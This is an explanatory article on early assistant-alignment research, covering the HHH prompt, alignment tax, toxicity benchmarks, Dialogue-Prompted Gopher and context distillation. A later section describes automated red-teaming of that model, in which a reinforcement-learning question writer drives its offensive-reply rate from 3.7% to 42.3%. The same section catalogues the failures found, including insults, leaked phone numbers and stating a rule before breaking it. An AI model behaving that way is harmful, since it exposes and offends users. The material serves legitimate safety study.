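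Researchers worried at the time that well-behaved models would be less capable, a loss they called the alignment tax. This loss is easy to measure for a prompt, because researchers can test the same model with and without it. Askell and colleagues used two programming tests and one language test.

HumanEval gives a model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the code to see if it works. QuixBugs is a set of small buggy programs, which the researchers turned into a similar function-writing test. For both tests, they used versions of their models trained on a further 100 billion tokens of Python code.

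The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse at programming but made the 13B and 52B models noticeably better. The researchers attribute the decline to the prompt confusing the small models. Most of the prompt has nothing to do with programming, so it may mainly distract a model with weak in-context learning. A larger model can infer that it is continuing a conversation with a competent assistant, which would write working code.

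The second result is harder to interpret because the test changed several things at once. In the unprompted condition, the model received only the programming problem. In the prompted condition, it also received the fourteen conversations, a new request for help with a function, and the assistant's false assurance that it had tested the code. The gain might come from the assistant's character, the conversational framing or the assurance alone. The assurance is a good candidate because Bai and colleagues noted that buggy code in a prompt typically makes models write worse code, and a statement that the code works could well have the opposite effect.

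The language test, Lambada, measures how well a model predicts the missing last word of a passage. In the prompted condition, the passage is presented as the assistant's draft of a story that a person asked for. The prompt lowered accuracy slightly, by roughly the same amount across model sizes. A constant loss is a smaller share of a better model's score. For example, two percentage points would be a tenth of the score for a model with 20% accuracy, but a fortieth for one with 80%.

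Formatting affected the Lambada results far more than the prompt did. The official version of the benchmark is all in lower case, with spaces before the punctuation and inside words such as "did n't", and the models did much worse on it than on a cleaned-up version. The researchers suggested that this sensitivity might count as a failure of alignment, since a person would want the same answer from either version. They had hoped the HHH prompt would narrow the gap between formats, but it did not.

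### The same pattern after RLHF

A few months later, Bai and colleagues found a similar relationship between model size and lost accuracy in models they had trained with RLHF. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the easy and challenge versions of ARC, and TriviaQA. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for the 13B and 52B models, which improved on every test except TriviaQA. With examples, RLHF made little difference to the large models.

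| Change to the model | Test | Small models | 13B and 52B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH prompt | HumanEval and QuixBugs | Worse | Better |
| HHH prompt | Lambada | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| RLHF | Average of seven tests, no examples | Worse | Better |
| RLHF | HumanEval | Worse | Better |

The researchers warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Training for good behaviour appears to reduce a small model's performance substantially, but at 52 billion parameters it improves performance slightly, an effect they called an "alignment bonus".

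This comparison calls for caution. The human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so the training data may have suited large models better. The multiple-choice test format, which lists the possible answers, also tends to help large models and hurt small ones. This made some results jump suddenly at a certain size, and Bai and colleagues called the look of those curves "arguably misleading". The RLHF results also aren't wholly independent of the prompting results. Anthropic usually started RLHF training from models that already behaved as if the HHH prompt were present, so the RLHF models may have inherited part of the prompt's effect.

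The programming results give a more direct comparison of the two methods. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models with extra training in Python, using feedback from ordinary conversations that contained very little code. They left out the 3B model because its training was unstable. Since RLHF makes a model's output less varied, they tried ten combinations of sampling settings for the 52B models and kept the best for each. They measured how often at least one of k attempts solved a problem, for values of k up to 100. RLHF improved the 52B model's results at every k, including large values, where varied output helps most.

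However, adding the HHH prompt to the Python model without RLHF improved its results more than RLHF did for many values of k. The prompt included a couple of coding examples, and the researchers used the same assurance that the assistant had tested the function. Most of the alignment bonus on this test was therefore available without human feedback. When the researchers added buggy code to the input, the RLHF models did no better than the models they had started from.

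The finding that training harms large models less has some recent support from a very different test. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how far models fall short of the unpredictability of human fiction. Models trained to follow instructions had a larger shortfall than their base models, and the study treats the difference as an alignment tax. This tax shrank with size in the OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 families, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The base models' shortfall barely changed with size, so the instruction-trained models improved almost entirely because the tax shrank.

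### What the trend implies

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, interpreted Anthropic's results optimistically in *[Linkpost] A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a forum post about the paper. He thought they showed that "alignability" increases with model size and supported a convenient form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world will form many of the same concepts. In Pope's version, more capable AI systems have better internal models of human values, and a little well-chosen training can connect those models to the systems' behavior.

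Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, replied that these conclusions were unjustified, because someone who expects alignment to fail can still expect a more capable model to understand human values better. He was fairly sure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that alignment is extremely hard, would have confidently predicted the same results. Kokotajlo also expected alignment to be hard, and he would have predicted them too.

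His argument follows the rule for updating on evidence. Let E be the result that larger models behave better when prompted. Then

odds of "easy" after E = odds of "easy" before E × P(E | easy) / P(E | hard)

where "easy" and "hard" are the two views of alignment. Suppose the optimists would have given the result a probability of 95% and the pessimists 90%. The ratio is then 1.06, and someone who started at 50% should move only to about 51%. The result would be strong evidence only if pessimists had expected something else.

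Pope accepted that the findings wouldn't change Yudkowsky's or Kokotajlo's views. He said they really disagreed about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Pope thought researchers might one day locate a model's representation of human values and extract it, and he saw the results as "somewhat weak" evidence that such a component exists and that training can reach it. He was hopeful because he thought standard training methods made models needlessly hard to understand. Dropout, for example, switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each training step. If a single neuron stood for "tree", a network with 10% dropout would lose the concept a tenth of the time, so training spreads it over many neurons. He argued that concepts might be easier to find in models trained with different methods.

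He later added more of the paper's results to his post: the falling alignment tax on programming, the better harmlessness scores even though the prompt contained no refusals, and the reversal on TruthfulQA. The harmlessness result supports him best because it suggests that large models connect politeness and helpfulness with a wider idea of good conduct, rather than merely copying the format of the examples. The TruthfulQA result was weaker than his summary implied, because much of it came from small models getting worse.

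Kokotajlo makes the stronger case about what the experiments prove. They test whether a model can recognise a well-behaved character and continue its lines, which takes knowledge and skill. The pessimists worry about whether a capable system will act on human values when it has reasons not to, and no test in the paper creates that situation. Askell and colleagues interpreted the results more as Kokotajlo did than as Pope did. They wrote that larger models do better at most tasks and that there was no reason to expect simple alignment tasks to be an exception. They also cautioned that the small loss of performance from prompting did not mean that stronger methods would cause none.

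### Later tests of prompts and model size

Lin and colleagues later ran the closest equivalent to Anthropic's experiment, testing base models at two sizes with and without an assistant prompt. Their prompt, about 1,000 tokens long, described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and then gave three questions with carefully styled answers. With the prompt, the average grade rose from 2.90 to 4.33 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 3.33 to 4.74 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The gains were practically equal, at 1.43 and 1.41.

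The scale stopped at 5, though, which left the larger model less room to improve. The smaller model closed 68% of the gap to a perfect grade and the larger one 84%. The larger model's advantage was clearest on safety. Both models started at around 1.5, and the prompt raised the smaller one to 4.29 and the larger one to 4.96. Unlike the HHH prompt, this one included a harmful request, about torturing a friend who had stolen money, with a reply that offered sympathy and better ideas. With eight examples, including another about safety, the smaller model reached 4.97 and nearly caught up. This suggests that large models need less explicit instruction to behave safely, which agrees with Anthropic's harmlessness result.

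Zhao and colleagues used the same three-example prompt on more base models and compared them with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades replies to a question and a follow-up on a scale of 1 to 10. They concluded that prompting works less well than training, especially for more capable base models.

| Base model | First question: prompted | First question: trained | Follow-up: prompted | Follow-up: trained |
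|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The scores for the first question do not support that conclusion. Within both Llama families, the prompted model came closer to the trained one as size increased, and the prompted Llama 2 70B scored higher than its trained counterpart. GPT-4's gap of 1.00 was smaller than that of either small Llama model. Most of the growing shortfall came from the follow-up questions. The prompt is a likely cause, because each of its examples ended after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to the examples, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Anthropic's and DeepMind's prompts already contained longer conversations, so this weakness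 may have affected the assistants of 2021 less.

The same experiments also show how much a prompt's apparent benefit depends on the sampling method. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With those settings, Zhao and colleagues found that the base model Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first question without any examples, against 7.00 with the prompt. More random sampling hurt the unprompted model most. Anthropic's human comparisons used fairly random sampling, so a prompt may have mattered more in them than it would have with less random sampling. Recent base models may also need less help because their training text contains more conversations with assistants.

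Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested prompts for particular tasks, and several found that small models gained more. In *PRIME* (2026), a prompting method for algorithmic problems raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, the smallest model tested, from 24.3% to 83.8%. This was the largest relative gain of any model, but gains in percentage points were fairly similar across sizes until the best models approached the maximum. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reworded the instructions for a range of tasks and found that Llama 3 8B benefited more than the 70B version on most of them. The larger model gained more on five, including program execution and information extraction. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested one tightly constrained prompt for math problems at three levels of model capability and found that it helped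 a weaker model but hurt the strongest.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's because the prompts help in different ways. A prompt for an algorithmic problem can spell out steps that a small model would otherwise miss but a large model may take anyway. The HHH prompt contains almost nothing that would help with a specific test question, so the model has to infer a character from fourteen conversations and work out how that character would behave in a new situation, which requires an ability that small models lack.

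Even for task prompts, small models don't always have the advantage. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined the 7.7% of benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones with standard prompts. An instruction to keep the answer short put the larger models ahead. The larger models could already solve these problems, but the standard prompts masked that ability.

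## Did the prompt keep large models from producing toxic replies?

The HHH comparisons measured which of two ready-made replies a model favoured. Anthropic and DeepMind also tested what prompted models write after an offensive input. In both experiments, larger plain base models tended to produce more toxic text, but larger prompted models did not. However, these results are averages over a fixed set of inputs, and both laboratories changed other things besides the prompt. Another DeepMind team searched for questions that would make DPG respond badly and collected more than 18,000 offensive replies.

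### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, the benchmark that both laboratories used. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with the Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Toxic sentences are rare, so the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They then cut each sentence in half. The model under test continues the first half, which is about 12 tokens long. About 22,000 of these openings score at least 0.5 and count as toxic.

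A model can continue the same opening in many ways, so the researchers sampled 25 continuations for each. Let sᵢⱼ be the score of continuation j of opening i, and let N be the number of openings. Three summaries of these scores are useful:

- Average toxicity: (1/25N) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ
- Expected maximum toxicity: (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ
- Toxicity probability: the share of openings for which maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5

Gehman and colleagues reported expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, which describe a model's worst output in 25 attempts. When the opening half-sentence was not toxic, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50, meaning that half of these openings led to toxic text at least once. On toxic openings, the figures were 0.75 and 0.87.

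### Anthropic's experiment

Askell and colleagues drew 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic openings and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They scored the continuations with an open-source toxicity detector, which was easier to use than Perspective, and reported the average score.

Without the HHH prompt, average toxicity rose steadily with model size on both toxic and non-toxic openings. With the prompt, it fell significantly on non-toxic openings. On toxic openings, the prompt's benefit grew with model size and became clearly larger at about 13 billion parameters.

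The distribution of scores helps to explain the rise. Most continuations scored either very low or very high for toxicity, with few in between. As the plain models grew, a larger share of their continuations fell in the high group, so they were producing toxic text more often rather than making all their text slightly more toxic. In the largest model, the prompt shifted the distribution back towards the low group.

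The worst-case measures varied widely and did not change smoothly with model size. On toxic openings, the prompt reduced the expected maximum toxicity for the larger models but increased it for the smaller ones.

### DeepMind's experiment

Rae and colleagues first tested the plain Gopher models on a tenth of the benchmark, generating continuations of up to 100 tokens and scoring them with Perspective. Larger models matched the tone of the opening more closely. When the opening was toxic, their continuations were more toxic than those of smaller models, although the increase levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters.

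In one published example, the opening text called a politician a racist and a sexist and broke off in the middle of the list. It had a toxicity score of 0.86. The 44-million-parameter model continued it with muddled sentences about an election campaign, which scored 0.10. The 1.4-billion-parameter model followed the opening more closely and continued the list of insults, which made it better at prediction but also more toxic, with a score of 0.59.

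The choice of measure matters here too. On toxic openings, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.70 for the smallest model, 0.76 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for Gopher, with no clear trend. Another 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a different web collection, scored 0.70, so the training text probably mattered more than size. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, describes the earlier evidence that toxicity depends on model size as limited.

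For the prompted models, the researchers needed inputs that a user might say in a conversation. They selected texts from the benchmark that already contained a question mark and removed everything after the question mark. They took 500 of these from each quarter of the toxicity scale, gave each of the 2,000 to the prompted models as the user's message, and sampled 25 replies to each.

These replies tended to become slightly less toxic as model size increased from 117 million parameters, except on the most toxic questions. For highly toxic inputs, the researchers also compared each family with its own 44-million-parameter model. The plain models became more toxic than that baseline as they grew, while the prompted ones stayed close to it. Rae and colleagues suggested that larger models may take better account of the prompt, which describes Gopher as respectful, polite and inclusive.

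### Why the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Rae and colleagues noted that Anthropic had also found that prompting kept toxicity from rising with model size. They took this as evidence that the effect is reliable "across different language models and toxicity classifiers". The two laboratories used different models, prompts and scorers, so a quirk of one model family or one scorer is unlikely to explain the shared pattern. But neither laboratory gave its plain and prompted models the same input, and this shared flaw weakens the argument.

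| | Anthropic | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Input to plain models | 1,000 openings | About 10,000 openings |
| Input to prompted models | HHH prompt, then the same openings inside a request for a non-toxic completion | Dialogue prompt, then 2,000 questions |
| Longest continuation | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Scorer | Open-source detector | Perspective API |
| Main measure | Average toxicity | Average toxicity, by toxicity of the input |

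In Anthropic's prompted condition, the person gives the opening of a sentence and asks for help completing it "to say something non-toxic". The assistant agrees and announces a "non-harmful completion", and then the opening is repeated. The plain models received only the opening. The difference between the two conditions therefore combines the effects of the fourteen conversations and the explicit request, and larger models are probably better at following both. Separating these effects would have required testing each without the other.

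*LLaMA* (2023), which introduced a family of base models from Meta, reports their scores on a toxicity benchmark with and without an instruction to complete the sentence in a "polite, respectful, and unbiased manner". The prompts included no sample conversations. At 33 billion parameters, the instruction lowered average toxicity from 0.107 to 0.087. Across the family, however, toxicity rose with size, especially with the instruction.

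This result suggests that Anthropic's request may not explain the whole effect and that the sample conversations could also have contributed. It also contradicts the broader idea that any polite context stops toxicity from growing with model size. The comparison is loose because the LLaMA test used different models and generated only one continuation per opening, always choosing the most probable token.

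The toxicity scores in Anthropic's experiment were also sensitive to the dialogue format. The models sometimes continued past their own reply and wrote a thank-you from the person. The detector scored this text too, and with a limit of 20 tokens, it could make up much of the sample. Letting the models write these thanks lowered average toxicity by more than the HHH prompt itself did. The researchers blocked the tokens that start a new turn, so their main results don't include this effect, but other effects of the format could have remained.

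DeepMind's comparison has a different problem. The most natural continuation of half an insult is the other half, by the same author, while a question is answered by someone else. A larger model that keeps better track of who is speaking might therefore continue insults more faithfully but answer toxic questions calmly, even if the prompt never mentioned respect. Comparing each family with its smallest model removes any constant difference between the two kinds of input, but not one that changes with model size. To remove that, the researchers would have had to give the plain models the questions as well, in a dialogue without the role description.

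The prompts probably reduced average toxicity in large models, since both laboratories found a reduction and the mechanism is plausible. There is much weaker evidence that the assistant's described character caused the reduction, or that toxicity always stays constant as models get larger if they are prompted to be polite.

### What the scorers measured

The two scorers were also not fully independent. Anthropic trained its detector on data that Jigsaw had released for a competition, and Askell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.829 between its scores and Perspective's. They measured this on the benchmark's human-written openings, not on the models' continuations. Scorers may do worse on text from models. When three members of Gehman's team rated samples themselves, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with Perspective's scores on web documents, but only 0.65 on text from GPT-2.

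Perspective also has known biases. It has rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they name an identity. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared its scores with people's judgements. Of the comments that Perspective rated much too high, 82% contained profanity. Attacks on people's identity were the largest group among those it rated much too low, at 39%. A prompt that stopped a model from swearing but not from expressing prejudice could therefore appear more successful than it was.

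The scores are still useful despite these errors. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested several ways of making models less toxic and found that average human ratings and average Perspective scores moved together. But when individual texts from the treated models had high Perspective scores, people often found them less toxic than their scores indicated. The scores are therefore better evidence for the direction of the average results than for the toxicity of a particular reply.

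Missing context is a more serious problem for DeepMind's test. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service, points out that it scores each text in isolation. If a user asks whether some group is worthless and the assistant replies "Yes, I think so", the reply contains no toxic word, so an assistant that agreed with its users' prejudices could score as low as one that politely objected. The problem affects Anthropic's results less, because its models completed sentences instead of answering questions.

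Later changes to Perspective also prevent precise comparisons with newer models, because Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every update. According to Hartmann and colleagues, rescoring the benchmark with a later version moved about 10,000 openings from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, cutting the number counted as toxic by 49%. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) therefore urges caution about comparing figures between studies. Comparisons within one experiment are safer if the researchers scored everything with the same version. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to repeat DeepMind's scoring exactly.

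### A search for DPG's failures

Rae and colleagues themselves called their test "quite a straightforward stress-test": a user says something toxic and the researchers look at the reply. In parallel, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried adversarial probing of DPG at a scale that human testers could not match. Their method had three steps:

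1. A second copy of Gopher, without the assistant prompt, wrote questions by continuing a plain list of questions to ask someone.
2. DPG answered each question.
3. A classifier estimated the probability that the answer was offensive, and the researchers counted every answer at 0.5 or above.

The classifier was a 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher model that the team had trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. Unlike Perspective, it took the preceding conversation into account. The researchers had found Perspective and similar tools inaccurate without that context.

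The first run produced 500,000 different questions, and the classifier labeled 18,444 of DPG's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. Most of the questions were ordinary small talk about work, family or hobbies, and only 2.3% were offensive. DPG replied offensively to an inoffensive question in 3.1% of all exchanges, which accounts for about 84% of its offensive replies. DeepMind's earlier test, which varied the toxicity of the user's message, could easily miss such failures.

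The team then tried three ways to make the questions draw offensive replies more often. It put successful questions into the question-writer's input as examples, trained the question-writer to imitate them, and used reinforcement learning with a higher reward when DPG's reply was more likely to be offensive. For comparison, the team also gave DPG questions that paid human testers had written to provoke other chatbots.

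| Source of questions | Offensive replies from DPG | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| List with successful examples | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Training on successful questions | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three settings | 13.9%, 27.7%, 42.3% | 13.5%, 19.5%, 18.9% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 35.6% |

The setting that drew offensive replies most often produced less varied questions. 78% of them contained the same word, because the question-writer had converged on one successful pattern. The mildest setting produced questions about as varied as the human-written ones and slightly more effective. A large model wasn't necessary, since a 7-billion-parameter question-writer using the plain list drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time.

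These percentages depend on the classifier, which was correct on about 85% of its own test conversations. Some of the replies it flagged with the most confidence are debatable, such as one about going back in time to kill baby Hitler. The true rate could be higher or lower than 3.7%, but the published examples clearly show that many of the failures were real.

### The kinds of failure

DPG insulted users and people in general, expressed sexual or unethical desires, and repeated discriminatory jokes. One joke about dyslexia appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text. When a question assumed that DPG would like to do something wrong, it often accepted the premise. Perez and colleagues recommended adding examples to the prompt in which the assistant rejects a premise or refuses to answer.

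Some replies mentioned the prompt's rules and then broke them. In one, DPG wrote that its creators had told it to avoid political opinions, "but here goes anyway". People often mention a rule just before breaking it, both in fiction and in ordinary conversation, so a text predictor can still produce a violation after a description of the rule.

Besides using offensive language, DPG copied training text and gave out phone numbers. Of its replies to the 500,000 questions, 1,709 contained at least 13 consecutive words from the training text, sometimes without any sign that they were a quotation. In a separate test with 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 replies contained a phone number. DPG gave some real numbers as its own, including those of hospitals and private individuals.

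Another test checked whether DPG's replies were more offensive about some groups of people than others. The replies were positive about Jains and Sufi Muslims but often offensive about white men and other majority groups. The researchers attributed this bias to the prompt, which told DPG to be respectful and inclusive. They thought it led DPG to favour minorities whose values matched the prompt's description of DPG.

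DPG's rate of offensive replies tended to rise as conversations went on. The team had a model play a provocative user and generated 4,000 dialogues with each of several methods, with up to eight messages per speaker. The more of DPG's previous replies had been offensive, the more likely the next one was to be offensive too. In-context learning could explain this, since each reply becomes another example of how the assistant speaks, and after several rude replies the most recent examples contradict the prompt.

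### Averages and searches

A level average on a fixed test and thousands of failures under search are compatible because they answer different questions. Let t(q) be the probability that the assistant gives an offensive reply to question q, and let D(q) be the share of the test that consists of that question. The test estimates

A = Σ D(q) × t(q)

A search for questions that are likely to draw toxic replies doesn't change the model's chance of giving a toxic reply to any particular question. Using reinforcement learning to find such questions raised Dialogue-Prompted Gopher's (DPG's) rate of offensive replies from 3.7% to 42.3%, without any change to the model or its prompt.

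Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the assistant gives an offensive reply 5% of the time to 999 of them and 95% of the time to the last. Someone who finds the last question can get an offensive reply almost every time, but eliminating offensive replies to it would only lower the average from 5.09% to just under 5%, a change that most experiments would be too small to detect.

Even without a clever search, repetition turns a low rate into a likely failure. If each question has an independent probability p of an offensive reply, the chance of at least one in n questions is

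1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reply independently has a 3.7% chance of being offensive, the chance of at least one offensive reply is 61% over 25 questions and 98% over 100. A much safer assistant with a rate of 0.1% would still produce about 500 offensive replies to 500,000 questions. Gehman and colleagues had seen the same effect in base models generating text without a prompt. All five of their models could be expected to produce at least one text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 samples, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000.

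Perez and colleagues attacked only the 280-billion-parameter DPG, so their results can't show whether large prompted models are easier or harder to provoke than small ones. Anthropic tested this with human attackers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that larger prompted models were about as easy to provoke as smaller ones, while models trained with RLHF became harder to provoke as they grew.

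## Could fine-tuning replace the prompt?

A prompted assistant needs its prompt for every reply, because without it the base model goes back to continuing web pages. Researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind therefore tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller body of text. Anthropic trained models to imitate a prompted model, and these models nearly matched the prompted one on most tests. DeepMind fine-tuned Gopher on billions of tokens of dialogue and found no measurable gain over prompting.

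### The cost of keeping a prompt

A long prompt leaves less room for the conversation. When Askell and colleagues put the HHH prompt before other text, there was room for about 1,500 tokens of that text. If they used the full 8,192-token window, the prompt took up about 6,700 tokens, or four-fifths of it. The window also limits the prompt's length, so developers can't keep adding examples.

The prompt also uses computation and memory. The model has to process the prompt before it can start replying, and it needs the results to generate each token of the reply. A program can save those results and reuse them for the next user, but that takes extra engineering. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still gives delay and cost as reasons to remove prompts, and adds that a prompt may expose sensitive instructions to users.

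### Why training on the prompt is different

The simplest replacement is to fine-tune the model on the text of the prompt, but this has two problems. Fourteen conversations are a tiny training set, and a model that memorises them may lose some of its general ability. Training on a text also has a different effect from putting it in the model's input. In Anthropic's counting example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its input predicts 64 next, but a model trained on the list does not begin a new text with 64.

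Askell and colleagues tested a model on a list of numbers counting up from 1 and compared its errors with a rule from the mathematician Laplace. Under this rule, if something has happened n times in a row, the chance that it fails to happen next is roughly 1/n. After the first 63 numbers, that chance is about 1.6%, so a model that followed the rule would give 64 a probability of about 98%.

After enough training on the list, the fine-tuned models counted very confidently once a sequence had started. But the list always started at 1, so nothing in the training implied that they should start at 64.

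Fine-tuning on the HHH prompt makes the model more likely to generate conversations about pasta water and Emily Brontë. But the developers want a model that behaves as if it had just read the prompt's fourteen conversations and were starting a fifteenth.

### Context distillation

Askell and colleagues' solution was context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to give the same token probabilities as the model with the prompt. The model that reads the prompt is known as the teacher, and the one in training as the student. The student's weights, θ, change so as to reduce the loss

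L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt and X is the text that comes after it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single next token, with teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q, it is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x)/q(x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

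Suppose the text so far is "What is the capital of Peru?" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The prompted teacher assigns the highest probability to a token that begins an answer, while the student at first assigns it to one that begins another question.

| Next token | Teacher, p | Student before training, q | p ln(p/q) | Student after some training, q | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
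| "Lima" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.877 | 0.6 | 0.108 |
| "What" | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.183 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| "The" | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.584 | 1 | 0.027 |

Training adjusts the student's score for each token in proportion to p − q. At the start, this raises the score for "Lima" by 0.5 units and lowers those for "What" by 0.3 and "The" by 0.2. The adjustments shrink to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. Ordinary fine-tuning on one document in which "Lima" came next would keep pushing that token's probability towards 100%. Distillation therefore also transfers the prompted model's uncertainty to the student.

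Anthropic's procedure had four steps:

1. Collect text. Half of it was ordinary pretraining text. The other half came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, with each question presented as the human's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply.
2. Put the HHH prompt in front of each text, followed by the label that opens a new message from the human.
3. Run the 52-billion-parameter model (52B) over the result, and store its 50 most probable next tokens at each position, with the logarithms of their probabilities.
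4. Train models of every size to match the stored values without the prompt.

The vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, so storing only 50 per position saved a lot of space. The researchers combined the rest into one extra category, so the loss compared 51 probabilities. If they had stored only the top token in the example above, there would have been two categories, with 0.7 for "Lima" and 0.3 for everything else.

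The training was short and didn't require people to write example answers or judge replies. Bai and colleagues, who followed the same recipe, used 350 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training text, and one-twentieth of the original learning rate.

The results for small models are harder to interpret because the 52B model was the teacher for every student, so a small student learned from a larger model as well as from the prompt. Only the 52B student learned to imitate a prompted copy of itself, and its loss fell to very low values. The larger teacher may have had a modest effect. When Rae and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to match a 7.1-billion-parameter one without a prompt, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 28.6, compared with 29.5 for a model of the same size trained in the usual way and 21.7 for the teacher.

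### How close distillation came to the prompt

On most of Anthropic's tests, the distilled models performed about as well as the prompted ones. Both methods reduced average toxicity by similar amounts in the larger models, and both slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word. On the HHH comparisons, distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the text of the prompt.

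Distillation's advantage depended on testing the models without a prompt. When the researchers put two conversations between a human and an assistant before the test items, the models fine-tuned on the prompt improved, and distillation's lead became much smaller. The counting example suggests an explanation, since a model fine-tuned on a list can count but needs a sign that a list has begun. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on the prompt may be able to write like the assistant but need a sign that it is in such a conversation. A developer who can include two example conversations therefore gains little from distillation.

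The people who talked to the models slightly preferred the prompted ones. Distilled models won 46% of their comparisons with fully prompted models at both 13B and 52B, a deficit of about 28 Elo points. (The paper gives the preference for the prompted model as about 53% in its text, but its table of win rates implies 54%.) Askell and colleagues called this weak evidence of a loss. If the choices were split evenly among the pairs of models, each pair had about 430, and neither result alone is two standard errors from 50%. But the result was the same at both sizes, which makes a small real loss more likely.

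When compared against models given the full prompt of fourteen conversations, models with all fourteen distilled into their weights did about as well as models with only one conversation in their prompt.

The training text may explain some of the loss. The student learned to match the teacher on web pages and Stack Exchange answers, all written by people. In a live conversation, it had to continue from its own earlier replies, which it had not seen in training.

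### Dialogue-Tuned Gopher

Rae and colleagues also tried the more conventional method of training on dialogue. Two earlier chatbots, Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot, had learned from large collections of dialogue, and the researchers wanted to know whether Gopher would benefit too. They searched MassiveWeb, the web portion of Gopher's training text, for passages laid out like interview transcripts, with at least six consecutive labeled paragraphs alternating strictly between two speakers. They then fine-tuned Gopher on these passages for about 5 billion tokens, roughly six million times the length of the dialogue prompt, and called the result Dialogue-Tuned Gopher.

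Participants in the comparison held a conversation and, at each turn, chose between a reply from the tuned model and one from Dialogue-Prompted Gopher (DPG). Whichever reply they chose, the conversation always continued with DPG's reply in one condition and the tuned model's in the other. The researchers expected the first condition to favour DPG slightly, since the conversation would stay closer to what that model would write. They collected 1,400 ratings and, to their surprise, found no significant preference in either condition.

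| Conversation continued with | Share of choices for the tuned model |
|---|---|
| DPG's replies | 0.50 ± 0.04 |
| The tuned model's replies | 0.49 ± 0.04 |

The paper's main text gives the result as "(50 ± 0.04)%", which can't be right, because a standard error of 0.04 percentage points would require about 1.6 million ratings. The appendix gives the fractions in the table above, so the margin is four percentage points. The main text appears to have mixed fractions and percentages.

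Four points is still more than the standard error for 1,400 independent ratings, which is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,400) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. The likeliest explanation is that the margin is a 95% confidence interval and that each condition had about half of the ratings. That would give 1.96 × √(0.25/700), or about 0.037, which rounds to 0.04. Ratings from the same conversation are also related, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The experiment rules out a large advantage for either model, but the tuned model could have had a true win rate of 54%, a lead of 28 Elo points. That is as large as the difference Anthropic found between prompting and distillation.

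The experiment also leaves open whether fine-tuning can replace a prompt, because both models were given the dialogue prompt. It tested whether fine-tuning adds anything to the prompt, and there are good reasons to expect little. The prompt already set up a conversation and described the assistant. The fine-tuning transcripts came from a collection Gopher had already been trained on, and they showed people interviewing one another rather than an assistant helping a user. Fine-tuning on examples of good assistant replies is a stronger method, and DeepMind later tried it with Sparrow.

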